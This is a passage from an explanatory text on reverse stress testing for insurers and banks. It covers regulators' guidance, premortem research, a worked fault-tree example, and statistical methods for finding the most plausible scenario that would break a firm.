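It is also a bad sign if the directors first see the definition of failure when someone asks them to sign the results. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries wants the board and senior managers to agree on the definition early, especially if it is unusual. Directors who never accepted that losing the firm's largest distributor would cause the firm to fail can dismiss every scenario that begins with that loss.

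## Building scenarios by judgement and acting on them

Once the directors have agreed on what counts as failure, the firm has to find events that could cause it. It can search for them with a mathematical model, described in the next section, but few firms can model a loss of customer confidence this way. In its April 2011 answers to firms, the FSA described a procedure that relies mainly on informed judgement. Staff collect many candidate scenarios, work out what the firm could do in each, set aside those it would survive, and rank the rest by likelihood. The firm then tries to make changes so that those events would no longer cause it to fail.

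### Collecting candidates

The FSA gave firms no template and declined to say how complex a scenario should be. It had illustrated the test with a cube at its first workshops, and had to reassure firms that they didn't need eight scenarios to cover the extreme at each corner. It wanted a wide set of candidates, including slow declines and sudden collapses, each described in words first and in figures where possible. A British subsidiary that depended on a foreign parent had to look beyond the obvious scenario of the parent's failure for local events, such as an operational disaster, that would destroy only the subsidiary.

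An analyst may start a scenario from the cause, the consequence or the impact, but a real failure always runs from cause to consequence to impact. An analyst who started from the impact should therefore retell the scenario from the cause onward, which makes gaps easier to spot.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries suggests looking for candidate scenarios by asking what drives the firm's profits and what could make the assumptions behind them false. Last year's large gains can also point to scenarios, since whatever caused them could reverse, and so can any list of known weaknesses in the firm's models. The Institute also suggests including legal, IT and personnel staff in the discussion. In its 2013 survey of 18 UK life insurers, smaller firms found it harder to choose scenarios than larger firms did (4.4 against 3.4 on a six-point scale of difficulty), perhaps because they had fewer specialists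 to ask.

A single event can also combine risks that usually occur separately. The Institute's 2014 example is Scottish independence, which might have disrupted markets and an insurer's operations at the same time. An analyst can instead start with two problems that would together make the firm fail, and look for a common cause. Failing to find one is only weak reassurance, since the real cause may be something nobody could have foreseen.

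### Imagining that the failure has already happened

Project managers use a similar exercise called a premortem, and psychologists have tested it. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the usual steps. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are listed. In one session, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting warned that the team's software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

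Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment doesn't support Klein's claim that treating a future event as having already happened makes people 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it. A longer list is still useful to a firm that will filter it later, but it may not include what eventually causes the firm to fail.

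Several later experiments measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, under five conditions. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach in a university's email system. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group, but with so few students they could easily have missed one.

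Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. In the 2010 experiment, the premortem group also regained the most confidence after writing down solutions. A board could likewise regain confidence from a list of management actions, whether or not those actions would work.

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment that Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that scored well on both measures than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the historical project on which the exercise was based. Finding such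 risks is close to what a reverse stress test requires, but the experiment tested only one scenario, which was an engineering project.

The evidence that premortems change what people do is weaker. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results.

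In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams of game developers, 68 people in all, did premortems on their games. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs. Because every team did a premortem, nobody can tell whether they would have changed even less without one.

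An insurer's board could easily make the mistake that Gandhi and colleagues found and blame every imagined failure on the markets. The chair can guard against this by asking, for each scenario, which of the firm's own decisions left it exposed.

### Counting what the firm could do

A scenario counts as a reverse stress only if the firm still fails after using its management actions. Some of these actions fall on customers, such as higher charges or lower bonuses (additions to the guaranteed amount on some life policies). Others fall on the owners, such as a dividend cut or the sale of a subsidiary.

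The result depends on how much each action would help in the scenario. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries found that not all firms linked their actions to the scenario in this way. An insurer may plan to buy reinsurance, which is cover from another insurer, but during a pandemic it would struggle to insure itself against more deaths at a reasonable price. Investors may refuse to provide capital once the insurer's solvency is in doubt, and higher charges may drive customers away. An insurer that checks its solvency only occasionally may learn of the trouble too late to act. Other firms may be taking the same action at the same time, a problem that supervisors later found in firms' work.

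A firm that overestimates how much its management actions would help has to make the shocks in a reverse stress test larger until it fails even with those actions. The overestimate therefore can't help it pass, but it makes the scenario more extreme and easier for the board to dismiss. One safeguard is to calculate the damage with and without the actions, as 82% of respondents to the 2013 survey said they did. Another, used by about a third of the insurers, is a "war game" in which managers respond to a simulated crisis as it unfolds.

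### A life insurer's failure, traced backward

The invented insurer of the previous section has own funds of £150m and a Minimum Capital Requirement of £35m. Suppose it fails if its own funds are still below £35m after it has taken every action it can. It has sold pensions that guarantee a minimum income for life. Its managers ask what could cost it more than £115m, and four events come up:

- Long-term interest rates fall by two points. The insurer must then set aside another £80m today to pay the same guaranteed incomes.
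- Share prices fall by 40%, which costs it £50m.
- Its main reinsurer collapses, which costs it £60m.
- A court rules that it may not cut bonuses to pay for the guarantees. In this example, the ruling costs nothing by itself.

The insurer could take two management actions. Cutting bonuses would save £40m, unless the court forbids it. Selling its fund-management business would raise own funds by £30m, but by only £10m after a fall in share prices, because the business earns its fees from share funds.

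| Events | Loss before actions (£m) | Gained from actions (£m) | Own funds left (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates, shares | 130 | 50 | 70 |
| Rates, reinsurer, court | 140 | 30 | 40 |
| Shares, reinsurer, court | 110 | 10 | 50 |
| Rates, shares, court | 130 | 10 | 30 |
| Rates, shares, reinsurer | 190 | 50 | 10 |

No single event or pair of events is fatal. The insurer fails only if rates and share prices both fall and either the reinsurer collapses or the court rules against it. Engineers would draw this as a fault tree, a diagram of which events, alone or together, produce a failure:

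```
Own funds stay below £35m
└── ALL of these happen:
    ├── Long-term interest rates fall by two points
    ├── Share prices fall by 40%
    └── AT LEAST ONE of these happens:
        ├── The main reinsurer collapses
        └── A court forbids the bonus cut
```

If the managers had assumed that their actions would always bring in £70m, they would have found only the scenario with the reinsurer. An analyst who looks only for losses will miss the court ruling, because it harms the insurer by making one of those actions unavailable.

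Equitable Life, a British insurer, got into trouble in a similar way. It had sold pensions with guaranteed annuity rates, and when market rates fell below them, it paid smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee. In July 2000 the House of Lords ruled that it could not reduce bonuses in this way. Equitable put itself up for sale, found no buyer and closed to new business that December. Both the bonus cut and the sale would have looked reasonable on a list of management actions.

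A fault tree also contains only the causes that somebody thought of. The one above has no branch for fraud, or for the loss of the advisers who sell most of the pensions, and a director could easily miss this. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out. People also judged a branch more important when it was split in two, so the way an analyst draws the tree can affect which dangers the board worries about.

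Experience in the business may not help much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo removed six of the twelve causes from one branch of a tree and showed it to managers in the hospitality industry. The managers should have moved the probability of the missing causes to the "all other" category, but they moved very little of it. An insurer therefore can't rely on an "all other" category. It would probably do better to have a second group draw its own tree without seeing the first, and compare the two.

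### Ranking the survivors

The FSA asked firms to submit the most likely of the scenarios in which they would fail. Firms could rank the scenarios by likelihood instead of assigning probabilities. Ranking suits events such as a court ruling, for which a precise probability would be mostly guesswork.

To rank the two scenarios, the insurer's managers have to compare how likely a reinsurer's collapse and a defeat in court would be in a bad market, because both scenarios already include a fall in interest rates and share prices. In an ordinary year, the managers might consider the collapse much less likely than the defeat. But the fall could hurt the reinsurer too, and low rates would make the guarantees more valuable and give customers more reason to sue.

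A ranking doesn't show whether the firm must act, because the top scenario might have a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. SYSC 20 required action if the risk of failure was unacceptably high for the firm. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries recommends assigning probabilities where possible and leaving them out where they would be pure judgement. For a scenario at the top of the list, even a rough range seems better than no estimate, because the board otherwise has no figure to compare with its risk appetite.

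The FSA expected the board to suggest events that could cause failure, challenge the results and approve changes to the method. Directors are more useful when they do this than when they only sign off the work. In the example, a director might ask who would buy the fund-management business after a 40% fall in share prices, and why anyone would pay even £10m.

### Making the same events survivable

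After finding the scenarios that its actions can't prevent, the firm looks for ways to survive them. The FSA suggested strengthening the existing actions or creating the conditions for new ones. For example, the insurer could agree terms in advance with a buyer for its fund-management business, or arrange for investors to provide capital if it gets into trouble. The Institute points out that some responses to a crisis would work just as well beforehand. An insurer that would reduce the risk in its staff pension scheme after a crash, for example, might as well do so now.

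The fault tree helps with the choice. Demanding collateral from the reinsurer would make the insurer safer against the reinsurer's collapse but no safer in the court scenario. Falling rates are part of both fatal scenarios, so protection against them helps in both. Suppose the insurer switches some investments into long-dated bonds that would gain £40m if rates fell by two points. It would then have £70m left in the court scenario and £50m in the reinsurer scenario, and would survive either.

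All four events together would still leave the insurer with only £10m, so the next reverse stress test can start from there. The protection can also create new risks. If the insurer used derivatives instead of bonds, a rise in rates could lead to demands for collateral, and it might run short of cash.

### Leaving out the dismissed scenarios

The FSA required firms to document how they chose their final scenarios, but not the scenarios they had dismissed as too unlikely. It said firms might wish to record everything they had considered, for their own reference and for later tests. It gave no reason for making this optional, but a complete record could be long, and staff might hesitate to suggest an embarrassing scenario if they expected a supervisor to read it.

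But without a record of the scenarios a firm dismissed, a supervisor can see the criteria it used and not which scenarios they ruled out. The next year's team may dismiss the same scenario without knowing that its predecessors did so when interest rates were very different. If the firm later fails, nobody can tell whether its staff never thought of the cause, which calls for more imagination, or thought of it and dismissed it, which calls for better judgement or better incentives. A later section discusses incentives. Keeping a record would also take little work, since each scenario needs only a line giving the reason for dismissing it and the name of the person who decided.

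### Keeping the results away from capital

The FSA promised not to turn the results directly into capital requirements, describing the test as an internal exercise to complement a firm's capital assessment. It said it wanted to understand what firms thought their weaknesses were and how they used the analysis to manage risk. More capital would also be a poor remedy for many of the failures in question; for example, it wouldn't bring back advisers who had stopped recommending an insurer.

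The example shows what could go wrong if supervisors used the results to set capital requirements. In the court scenario the insurer ends up with £30m, so a supervisor might demand another £5m. The managers could avoid this by claiming that the fund-management business would sell for £15m instead of £10m after a crash. Few supervisors could prove them wrong, and the scenario would disappear from the list.

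The FSA qualified this promise by warning that capital requirements could still rise if the exercise exposed general shortcomings in a firm's governance, and that newly discovered risks might affect the firm's capital assessment. A cautious firm might therefore still withhold its worst findings.

The promise means that a firm loses little by doing the work badly. If a submission was poor, the FSA planned to give feedback and let the firm try again. But the FSA could also hope for more candid answers, which it could compare across firms. If several insurers named the failure of the same outside supplier, for example, the FSA would learn of a danger that none of them could see alone.

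## Calculating the most plausible breaking scenario

The life insurer's managers had to rank their scenarios largely by judgement, because nobody has good statistics on court rulings. Loan losses and interest rates have long records, so a firm can try to calculate which breaking scenario is the most likely. The invented bank breaks whenever 0.6x + 2y is at least 5, where x is loan losses in % and y is the rise in rates in percentage points. The firm looks for the pair of x and y in that range with the highest probability density, which measures how concentrated outcomes are around a point.

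*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) states the problem this way for any number of risk factors, and *Robust Risk Estimation and Hedging* (Kopeliovich, Novosyolov and colleagues, 2015) takes the same approach. The problem has a short exact solution if the factors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the loss is a weighted sum of them. The next section covers real factors and losses, which often break both conditions.

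### Distance from normal conditions

The bank needs to know how x and y are distributed, which its balance sheet does not show. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 percentage points a year for x, as before, and 1 point for y. Both average zero, because x counts only losses beyond those expected and the bank expects no change in rates. A negative x means fewer borrowers default than expected.

If the two factors are unrelated, an analyst can measure how unusual a pair is by counting standard deviations for each factor and combining them as Pythagoras would:

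distance = √((x/2)² + (y/1)²)

The four breaking scenarios from the first section then come out as follows.

| Loan losses, x (%) | Rise in rates, y (points) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.69 |
| 8.33 | 0 | 4.17 |

The density of a normal distribution is proportional to exp(−distance²/2), so small differences in distance make large differences in density. The second scenario has nearly 600 times the density of the last.

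Related factors need one more number, their covariance. This is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it equals their correlation times both standard deviations. A factor's covariance with itself is its variance, here 4 for x and 1 for y. Statisticians put these numbers in a table, the covariance matrix Σ, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance of x and y in the other two cells. Writing z for the pair (x, y), the general formula is

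distance = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

This is the Mahalanobis distance. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, interpret it as the number of standard deviations in a joint move. The distance is smaller for a move that fits the usual correlation than for an equally large move that goes against it. For example, if the correlation is −0.5, a year in which x and y both rise by one standard deviation has a distance of 2, while a year in which x rises and y falls by one standard deviation has a distance of 1.15.

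### Deriving the answer

Since density falls with distance from normal conditions, the most likely breaking scenario is the one closest to them. Its loss must also equal the threshold, ℓ. As Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) explain in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, if a scenario's loss exceeds the threshold, the analyst can shrink every shock slightly to get a more likely scenario in which the firm still fails.

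With a for the list of loss weights, here (0.6, 2), the problem becomes:

minimise ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z, subject to aᵀz = ℓ

At the best point, no small trade between the factors can keep the loss the same and shorten the distance. In calculus, this means that the gradient of the first expression, Σ⁻¹z, is a multiple λ of the gradient of the loss, a. So z = λΣa. Putting this into the constraint gives λ = ℓ/(aᵀΣa), and therefore

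z* = ℓΣa / (aᵀΣa)

In the formula, Σa is the vector of the factors' covariances with the loss, and aᵀΣa is the variance of the loss. Each factor therefore moves in proportion to its covariance with the loss. The distance to z* is the threshold divided by the standard deviation of the loss.

On a graph, all pairs at the same distance form an ellipse around zero. As the ellipse grows, it first touches the failure line at z*. Engineers use the same method to find the most likely way a structure could fail, and Hurlin and colleagues borrow their term for this point, the "design point".

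Hurlin and colleagues designed their version for the ECB's 2026 test. Their main formula for the failure point seems to contain an error. It takes 3% off the CET1 ratio instead of 3 percentage points, so a bank that starts at 15% would fail at 14.55% instead of 12%. In the linear case, z* is proportional to the threshold, so this error would make every shock in the resulting scenario far too small.

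### The invented bank, solved

If loan losses and interest rates are uncorrelated, Σa is (4 × 0.6, 1 × 2), or (2.4, 2). The variance of the loss is 0.6 × 2.4 + 2 × 2 = 5.44. Multiplying Σa by 5/5.44 gives loan losses of 2.2% and a rate rise of 1.8 points. The bank loses £1.3m on its loans and £3.7m on its bonds. The standard deviation of the loss is £2.33m, so the threshold is 2.14 standard deviations away, and a loss at least that large has a probability of about 1.6% a year.

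But the two factors may well be related, since central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong and borrowers can pay, and to cut them in recessions. If the correlation is −0.5, the covariance is −1, Σa becomes (0.4, 1.4), and the variance of the loss drops to 3.04 because the two risks partly offset each other. The most likely breaking scenario becomes loan losses of 0.7% and a rate rise of 2.3 points, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

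| Correlation | Loan losses (%) | Rise in rates (points) | Distance | Chance of losing £5m or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.7% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| −0.7 | −1.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.03% |

Changing the correlation from 0 to −0.5 makes failure almost eight times less likely and also changes which risks appear to threaten the bank. Bad loans cause about a quarter of the damage at a correlation of 0 but only 8% at −0.5, where the bank's managers could reasonably conclude that only interest rates matter. A board that tolerates a 1-in-100 chance of failure would have to act only if the correlation were 0.

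The data are unlikely to show which assumption is right. If 20 years of the bank's figures show a correlation of −0.25, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, which includes both assumptions. The correlation can also change. After an energy shock, rates and defaults might rise together, and the bank would be closer to the top row of the table. It seems safer to show the board several rows than to pick one.

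In the bottom row, the bank fails in a year when its borrowers do better than expected. Few people would invent such a scenario, but it is plausible because rates usually fall and the bonds gain when loans do badly. Losses large enough to break this bank therefore tend to come in years of sharply rising rates, when loans do well. Glasserman and colleagues found something similar in a basket of currencies, half of it in pounds. In the most likely scenario for a large monthly loss, the pound fell by 4.4% against the dollar and the yen rose by 1.0%, because the pound's largest falls had coincided with rises in the yen. The basket also held yen, so the yen's rise reduced the loss. They also found that the yen's movements varied widely when the pound fell, so the 1.0% is a rough guide at best.

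### Fixing one factor instead of the loss

Many stress testers start from a shock to one factor, such as interest rates, and then have to choose values for the others. They could leave these at their latest values or at their averages. Breuer and colleagues proved that, for a family of distributions that includes the normal, the most plausible choice is each factor's expected value given the shock. Sparviero and Viola get the same answer when they fix the fall in one asset class and assume normal returns.

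This makes a scenario coherent, but it doesn't find the most likely failure. For the bank with a correlation of −0.5, a rate rise fixed at 2.3 points would put expected loan losses 2.3 points below normal, so the bank would lose only £3.2m and survive. Rates would have to rise by 3.6 points to break the bank this way. That scenario is 3.6 standard deviations from normal, while the most likely failure is only 2.9, so an analyst who started from rates would think the bank safer than it is.

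### The worst loss within a limit

Breuer and colleagues mainly studied the converse of the reverse stress test, searching all scenarios within a set Mahalanobis distance for the worst loss. For a linear loss, *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency* (McNeil, 2012) gives the solution as kΣa/√(aᵀΣa), where k is the distance limit. This points in the same direction as z*. With uncorrelated factors and a limit of 3, the invented bank's worst case is loan losses of 3.1% and a rate rise of 2.6 points, which costs £7.0m. *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency* (McNeil and Smith, 2012) calls an insurer's worst case of this kind the "least solvent likely event".

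The analyst has to choose a limit on distance beforehand in one problem and a failure point in the other. Flood and Korenko point out in *Systematic Scenario Selection* that nobody has unambiguously defined a "severe yet plausible" scenario. A limit on distance makes "plausible" precise, but somebody still has to justify setting it at 3 rather than 4. The failure point is also debatable, but a bank can at least use its capital requirement and its lenders' behaviour to argue for one.

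To test their method, Breuer and colleagues modelled portfolios of 100 one-year loans worth €1m in total. The borrowers owed either euros or Swiss francs and were either fairly weak (rated B+) or fairly strong (BBB+). For comparison, they used a hand-picked scenario in which GDP shrinks by 3%, at a distance of 5.42. The table gives the bank's expected profit.

| Portfolio | Normal conditions (€) | GDP falls by 3% (€) | Worst case at the same distance (€) |
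|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weak borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, strong borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, weak borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, strong borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession hardly affected the franc loans. In the worst case, the bank's result on them fell short of normal by about 11% of the amount lent, more than the 8% it had to hold as capital. The main cause was the exchange rate. If the franc rises steeply, borrowers who earn euros owe far more than they can pay.

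The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because an analyst who knew that the loans were in francs would be unlikely to have tested GDP alone. For the euro loans, where GDP was the obvious choice, the search found scenarios that were only slightly worse. A distance of 5.42 standard deviations is also extreme. With a limit of 4, only the franc loans to weak borrowers made a loss, and with a limit of 2, no portfolio did.

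A board would have been wrong to dismiss the result for that reason. With a limit of 6, in the worst case the euro fell to 1.19 francs within a year. When the article appeared in September 2009, a euro was worth about 1.50 francs, and in August 2011 it was briefly worth little more than one. That fall took two years instead of one, but it suggests that the model greatly understated the likelihood of a large rise in the franc.

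The search also helps a bank decide what to change. Breuer and colleagues move one factor at a time to its worst-case value, leave the others at their normal values, and compare the loss with the full worst-case loss. For the weak franc borrowers with a limit of 4, the exchange rate alone explained 65% of the loss and the other factors less than 1%. The remaining third came from factors moving together, so testing each factor separately would have missed it. In the invented bank, the losses simply add up, and with uncorrelated factors about three-quarters of the loss comes from bonds. Halving the bonds' duration would cut the chance of failure from 1.6% to 0.07%, while replacing half of the loans with cash would cut it only to 0.8%.

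Earlier researchers had instead set the limit as the region that contains, say, 95% of all outcomes. That region has to expand as the analyst adds factors, even irrelevant ones. Breuer, in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss*, showed that the worst loss then grows for no good reason, and that a fixed Mahalanobis distance avoids this. In one example, two risk managers study the same bonds, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310, and the second finds a worst loss 1.4 times as large. If somebody added eight factors that had no effect on the invented bank, its worst loss within the 95% region would rise proportionally more, from £5.7m to £10.0m, which exceeds its entire capital.

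### Neighbours and averages

Other breaking scenarios are often almost as likely as the most likely one. With uncorrelated factors, every point on the invented bank's failure line with loan losses between 0.2% and 4.2% has at least half the density of the most likely point. At one end of that range rates rise by 2.4 points, and at the other by 1.2. The bank's managers would prepare for these scenarios quite differently, so reporting only the most likely point would give them a false sense of precision. Glasserman and colleagues warn against relying on one scenario, and Hurlin and colleagues suggest also listing breaking scenarios that are nearly as likely.

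Simulating many years and averaging those in which the bank fails gives a different scenario from the most plausible one, because many of those years go well past the failure point. For the invented bank with uncorrelated factors, the average failure has loan losses of 2.6% and a rate rise of 2.1 points, and it costs £5.8m instead of £5m. Glasserman and colleagues start with this average because it is easier to estimate from data, then correct it. The correction becomes negligible at very high thresholds when the factors are normally distributed, but not when they have heavy tails.

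The average can mislead more seriously when a firm can fail in opposite ways. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, studied a bank's portfolio of five currencies that lost money in some periods when the Canadian dollar rose and in others when it fell. Averaging the two kinds of losing scenario could produce a calm day on which the portfolio loses almost nothing. Searching for the single most likely losing scenario avoids that mistake but finds only one of the two dangers, so they split the data into two groups and searched each separately.

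### Density is not the probability of failure

Any exact pair of values has zero probability, including loan losses of 2.206% with a rate rise of 1.838 points. The probability density at that scenario is about 0.008 per squared percentage point. Multiplying the density by the area of a 0.1 by 0.1 point square around the scenario gives a chance of about 1 in 12,500 of landing in that square. A director might mistake this figure for the bank's chance of failure, which is the total over every breaking scenario and is about 200 times as high, at 1.6%.

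Hurlin and colleagues instead score a scenario by the probability of a joint shock at least as far from normal in any direction. For the invented bank this is 10%, much higher than 1.6% because it includes years in which rates fall and the bank makes money. The score also depends on the number of factors. Adding eight irrelevant ones would raise it to 92%, although the bank would be no more likely to fail. The score can help compare scenarios within one model, but a board should not compare it with its risk appetite.

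McNeil mentions another measure of how likely a scenario is, called depth. To find the depth of a point, the analyst considers every straight line through it, works out the probability on each side of each line, and takes the smallest. If the factors are normal, ranking scenarios by depth gives the same order as ranking them by density. For the bank's most likely breaking scenario, the line with the smallest probability on one side is the failure line, so the depth is 1.6%, the same as the chance of failure.

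## Searching when tails are heavy, losses are non-linear or data are scarce

The formula for the most likely scenario that would break a firm assumes a bell curve and a linear loss. But real markets have crashes that a bell curve practically rules out, and many contracts lose money only once a price passes some level. Most firms also have few past disasters to use for estimates.

### Heavier tails

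For the invented bank with a correlation of −0.5 between loan losses and interest rates, the most likely failure combines loan losses of 0.7% with a rate rise of 2.3 points. To allow for crashes, statisticians often replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. The tails get heavier as the number of "degrees of freedom" falls.

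Under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same covariance matrix, the chance of losing £5m or more in a year rises from about 0.2% to 0.8%, but the most likely breaking scenario stays the same. The t density still falls steadily with distance from normal conditions, so the nearest breaking scenario remains the most likely. Hurlin and colleagues prove that this also holds when losses are non-linear.

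The probabilities from the two distributions differ by a larger factor for larger losses. A loss of £8m, which would wipe out the bank's capital, has a chance of about 1 in 450,000 under the normal distribution and 1 in 690 under the t. The matrix in the t formula is a scale matrix, which with four degrees of freedom is half the covariance matrix, so an analyst who enters the historical covariances unchanged would put the chance of losing £5m at 2.3% instead of 0.8%.

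The scenario does change if one factor has heavier tails than the other. Suppose that loan losses and rates are unrelated, and that loan losses follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom while rates follow a normal distribution. Loan losses are then 1.2% in the most likely £5m loss, down from 2.2% when both factors were normal, and 4.4% in the most likely £8m loss, up from 3.5%. For a given variance, a heavy-tailed distribution makes moderate losses rarer and extreme ones more common, so the heavier tail raises the scenario's loan losses only at the higher threshold.

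Loan losses are also skewed, since they can rise much further above their average than fall below it. McNeil and Smith allow for this by measuring each scenario's depth, which is the smallest probability on either side of any line through it. They keep every scenario whose depth is at least some chosen level, such as 0.5%, and pick the one that leaves the insurer with the least money. This requires a joint distribution for the factors, but not a symmetric one. Giorgi and McNeil show how to compute such sets for skewed distributions in *On the computation of multivariate scenario sets*.

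McNeil's *Scenario Sets, Risk Measures and Stress Testing Part 1* connects these sets to value-at-risk, the loss a firm exceeds only with a given small probability. For a linear loss and a normal or t distribution, the worst loss in the 0.5% set equals the 1-in-200 loss. The correlated bank survives that loss under the normal distribution (£4.5m) but not under the t distribution (£5.7m).

### More than one way to fail

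Suppose the correlated bank has also sold a contract that costs it £4m for every point by which interest rates fall beyond the first. Its bonds gain £2m a point when rates fall, so a large fall now hurts it. The bank has two very different breaking scenarios:

| | Loan losses (%) | Change in rates (points) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates rise | 0.7 | +2.3 | 2.9 |
| Recession | 5.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 |

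A computer usually looks for the most likely scenario by making small improvements until none is left. If it starts near one of these two, it will stop there without reaching the other. Hurlin and colleagues therefore run the search from many starting points. They add random variations on each result, drop those that are much less likely than the best, and start a shortlist with the most likely scenario. They then repeatedly add the candidate farthest from everything already on the list, until it has perhaps 5 to 12 entries. The starting points may not cover every way to fail.

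The choice of tails changes this shortlist but not the best scenario. The recession has 35% of the density of the rate rise under the normal distribution and 57% under the t distribution. An analyst who keeps scenarios with at least half the highest density would therefore report the recession only under the t. Hurlin and colleagues' statement that their sets stay the same under a t distribution is true only if the analyst fixes the cut-off as a distance.

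Kopeliovich and colleagues also look for several scenarios that are fairly likely, clearly distinct and not all mild. They have exact results for linear losses and elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and the t. For the bank without the extra contract, moving one standard deviation along the failure line from its most likely point gives loan losses of 2.6% with a rate rise of 1.7 points in one direction, and loan losses 1.3 points below normal with a rate rise of 2.9 points in the other. Under the normal distribution, each scenario has 61% of the density at that most likely point.

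Funds that trade options and similar contracts have more complicated losses. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) links the loss, the scenario and the scenario's plausibility. Given any one of these, the algorithm derives the other two. A fund manager can use it to find the most plausible cause of a given loss, or the worst loss at a given level of plausibility.

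### Estimating from past losses

A firm with a long record of losses can avoid choosing a distribution at the outset. Glasserman and colleagues use a technique called empirical likelihood:

1. Keep only the past days on which the portfolio lost at least the threshold amount.
2. Treat every weighted average of those days' market movements as a candidate for the average losing day. The more unequal the weights it needs, the less plausible the candidate.
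3. Draw a region around the plausible candidates.
4. Shrink the region towards normal conditions, because the average losing day is worse than the most likely one.

The best candidate is the plain average of the days kept, as Sparviero and Viola prove for their version of the technique. The region is a more useful output. Its shape comes from the data, and it requires no covariance matrix.

The last step does require assumptions about the tails. For very large losses, the right multiplier is 1 if the factors and the loss are jointly normal, and (ν − 1)/ν if they follow a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Market data often fit five to seven degrees of freedom, which gives multipliers of 0.80 to 0.86. The correlated bank with four degrees of freedom loses £6.9m in its average failure. Multiplying by 0.75 gives £5.2m, close to the £5m threshold. However, the proof that the region is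 reliable requires more than four degrees of freedom, so it does not cover this bank, which has exactly four.

The method also fails if the firm has never lost as much as the threshold. A trading desk with 3,000 days of data has about 30 days on which its loss exceeded the 99th percentile. The invented bank has one observation a year and a 0.8% annual chance of failure, so it would wait 125 years on average for its first relevant observation.

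Zhou and Nolde compared this method with their own, which uses vine copulas. A copula describes how factors move together, separately from how each behaves on its own. A vine copula builds this description from pairs of factors. The analyst first links the most closely related factors, then models the dependence that remains after accounting for those links, and so on. Each pair can have its own kind of dependence, so two currencies might crash together but rise independently. Analysts usually simplify the model by assuming that the relationship between two factors, given a third, doesn't depend on the third factor's value.

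In their first test, Zhou and Nolde drew 500 samples of 3,000 observations from a two-factor t distribution, which meets Glasserman and colleagues' assumptions. The empirical likelihood estimates were right on average but typically missed the true values by 8% for one factor and 13% for the other. The best vine estimates missed by about 2% and 5%. Under both methods, about half of the estimated scenarios produced losses slightly below the threshold, so a firm that needs a scenario to reach the threshold should check the loss and make the scenario more severe if necessary.

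The second test imitated a bank's real portfolio of four currencies. The empirical likelihood estimates overstated the movements of the pound and the Australian dollar by 31% and 50% on average, compared with 2% and 3% for the best vine estimates. This test favoured the vine estimates, because Zhou and Nolde had generated the data from a vine model.

They also used daily data from August 2008 to June 2020 on three real portfolios, for which the right answer is unknown. In the five-currency portfolio that could lose money in two opposite ways, the second kind of loss occurred mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and between March and June 2020. When they ignored this split, the empirical likelihood scenario mixed the two kinds and produced a loss smaller than the threshold, while the vine scenario showed only the more common kind.

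### Reweighting every outcome

A firm may want to know how its whole range of outcomes would change if failure became more likely. The analyst can simulate 100,000 years for the correlated bank, of which about 200 end in failure under the normal distribution. They then change the weights of the years until failure has, say, a 5% chance, while disturbing the weights as little as possible. A common measure of the disturbance is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. For N years with new weights wᵢ, it is

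relative entropy = Σ wᵢ ln(Nwᵢ)

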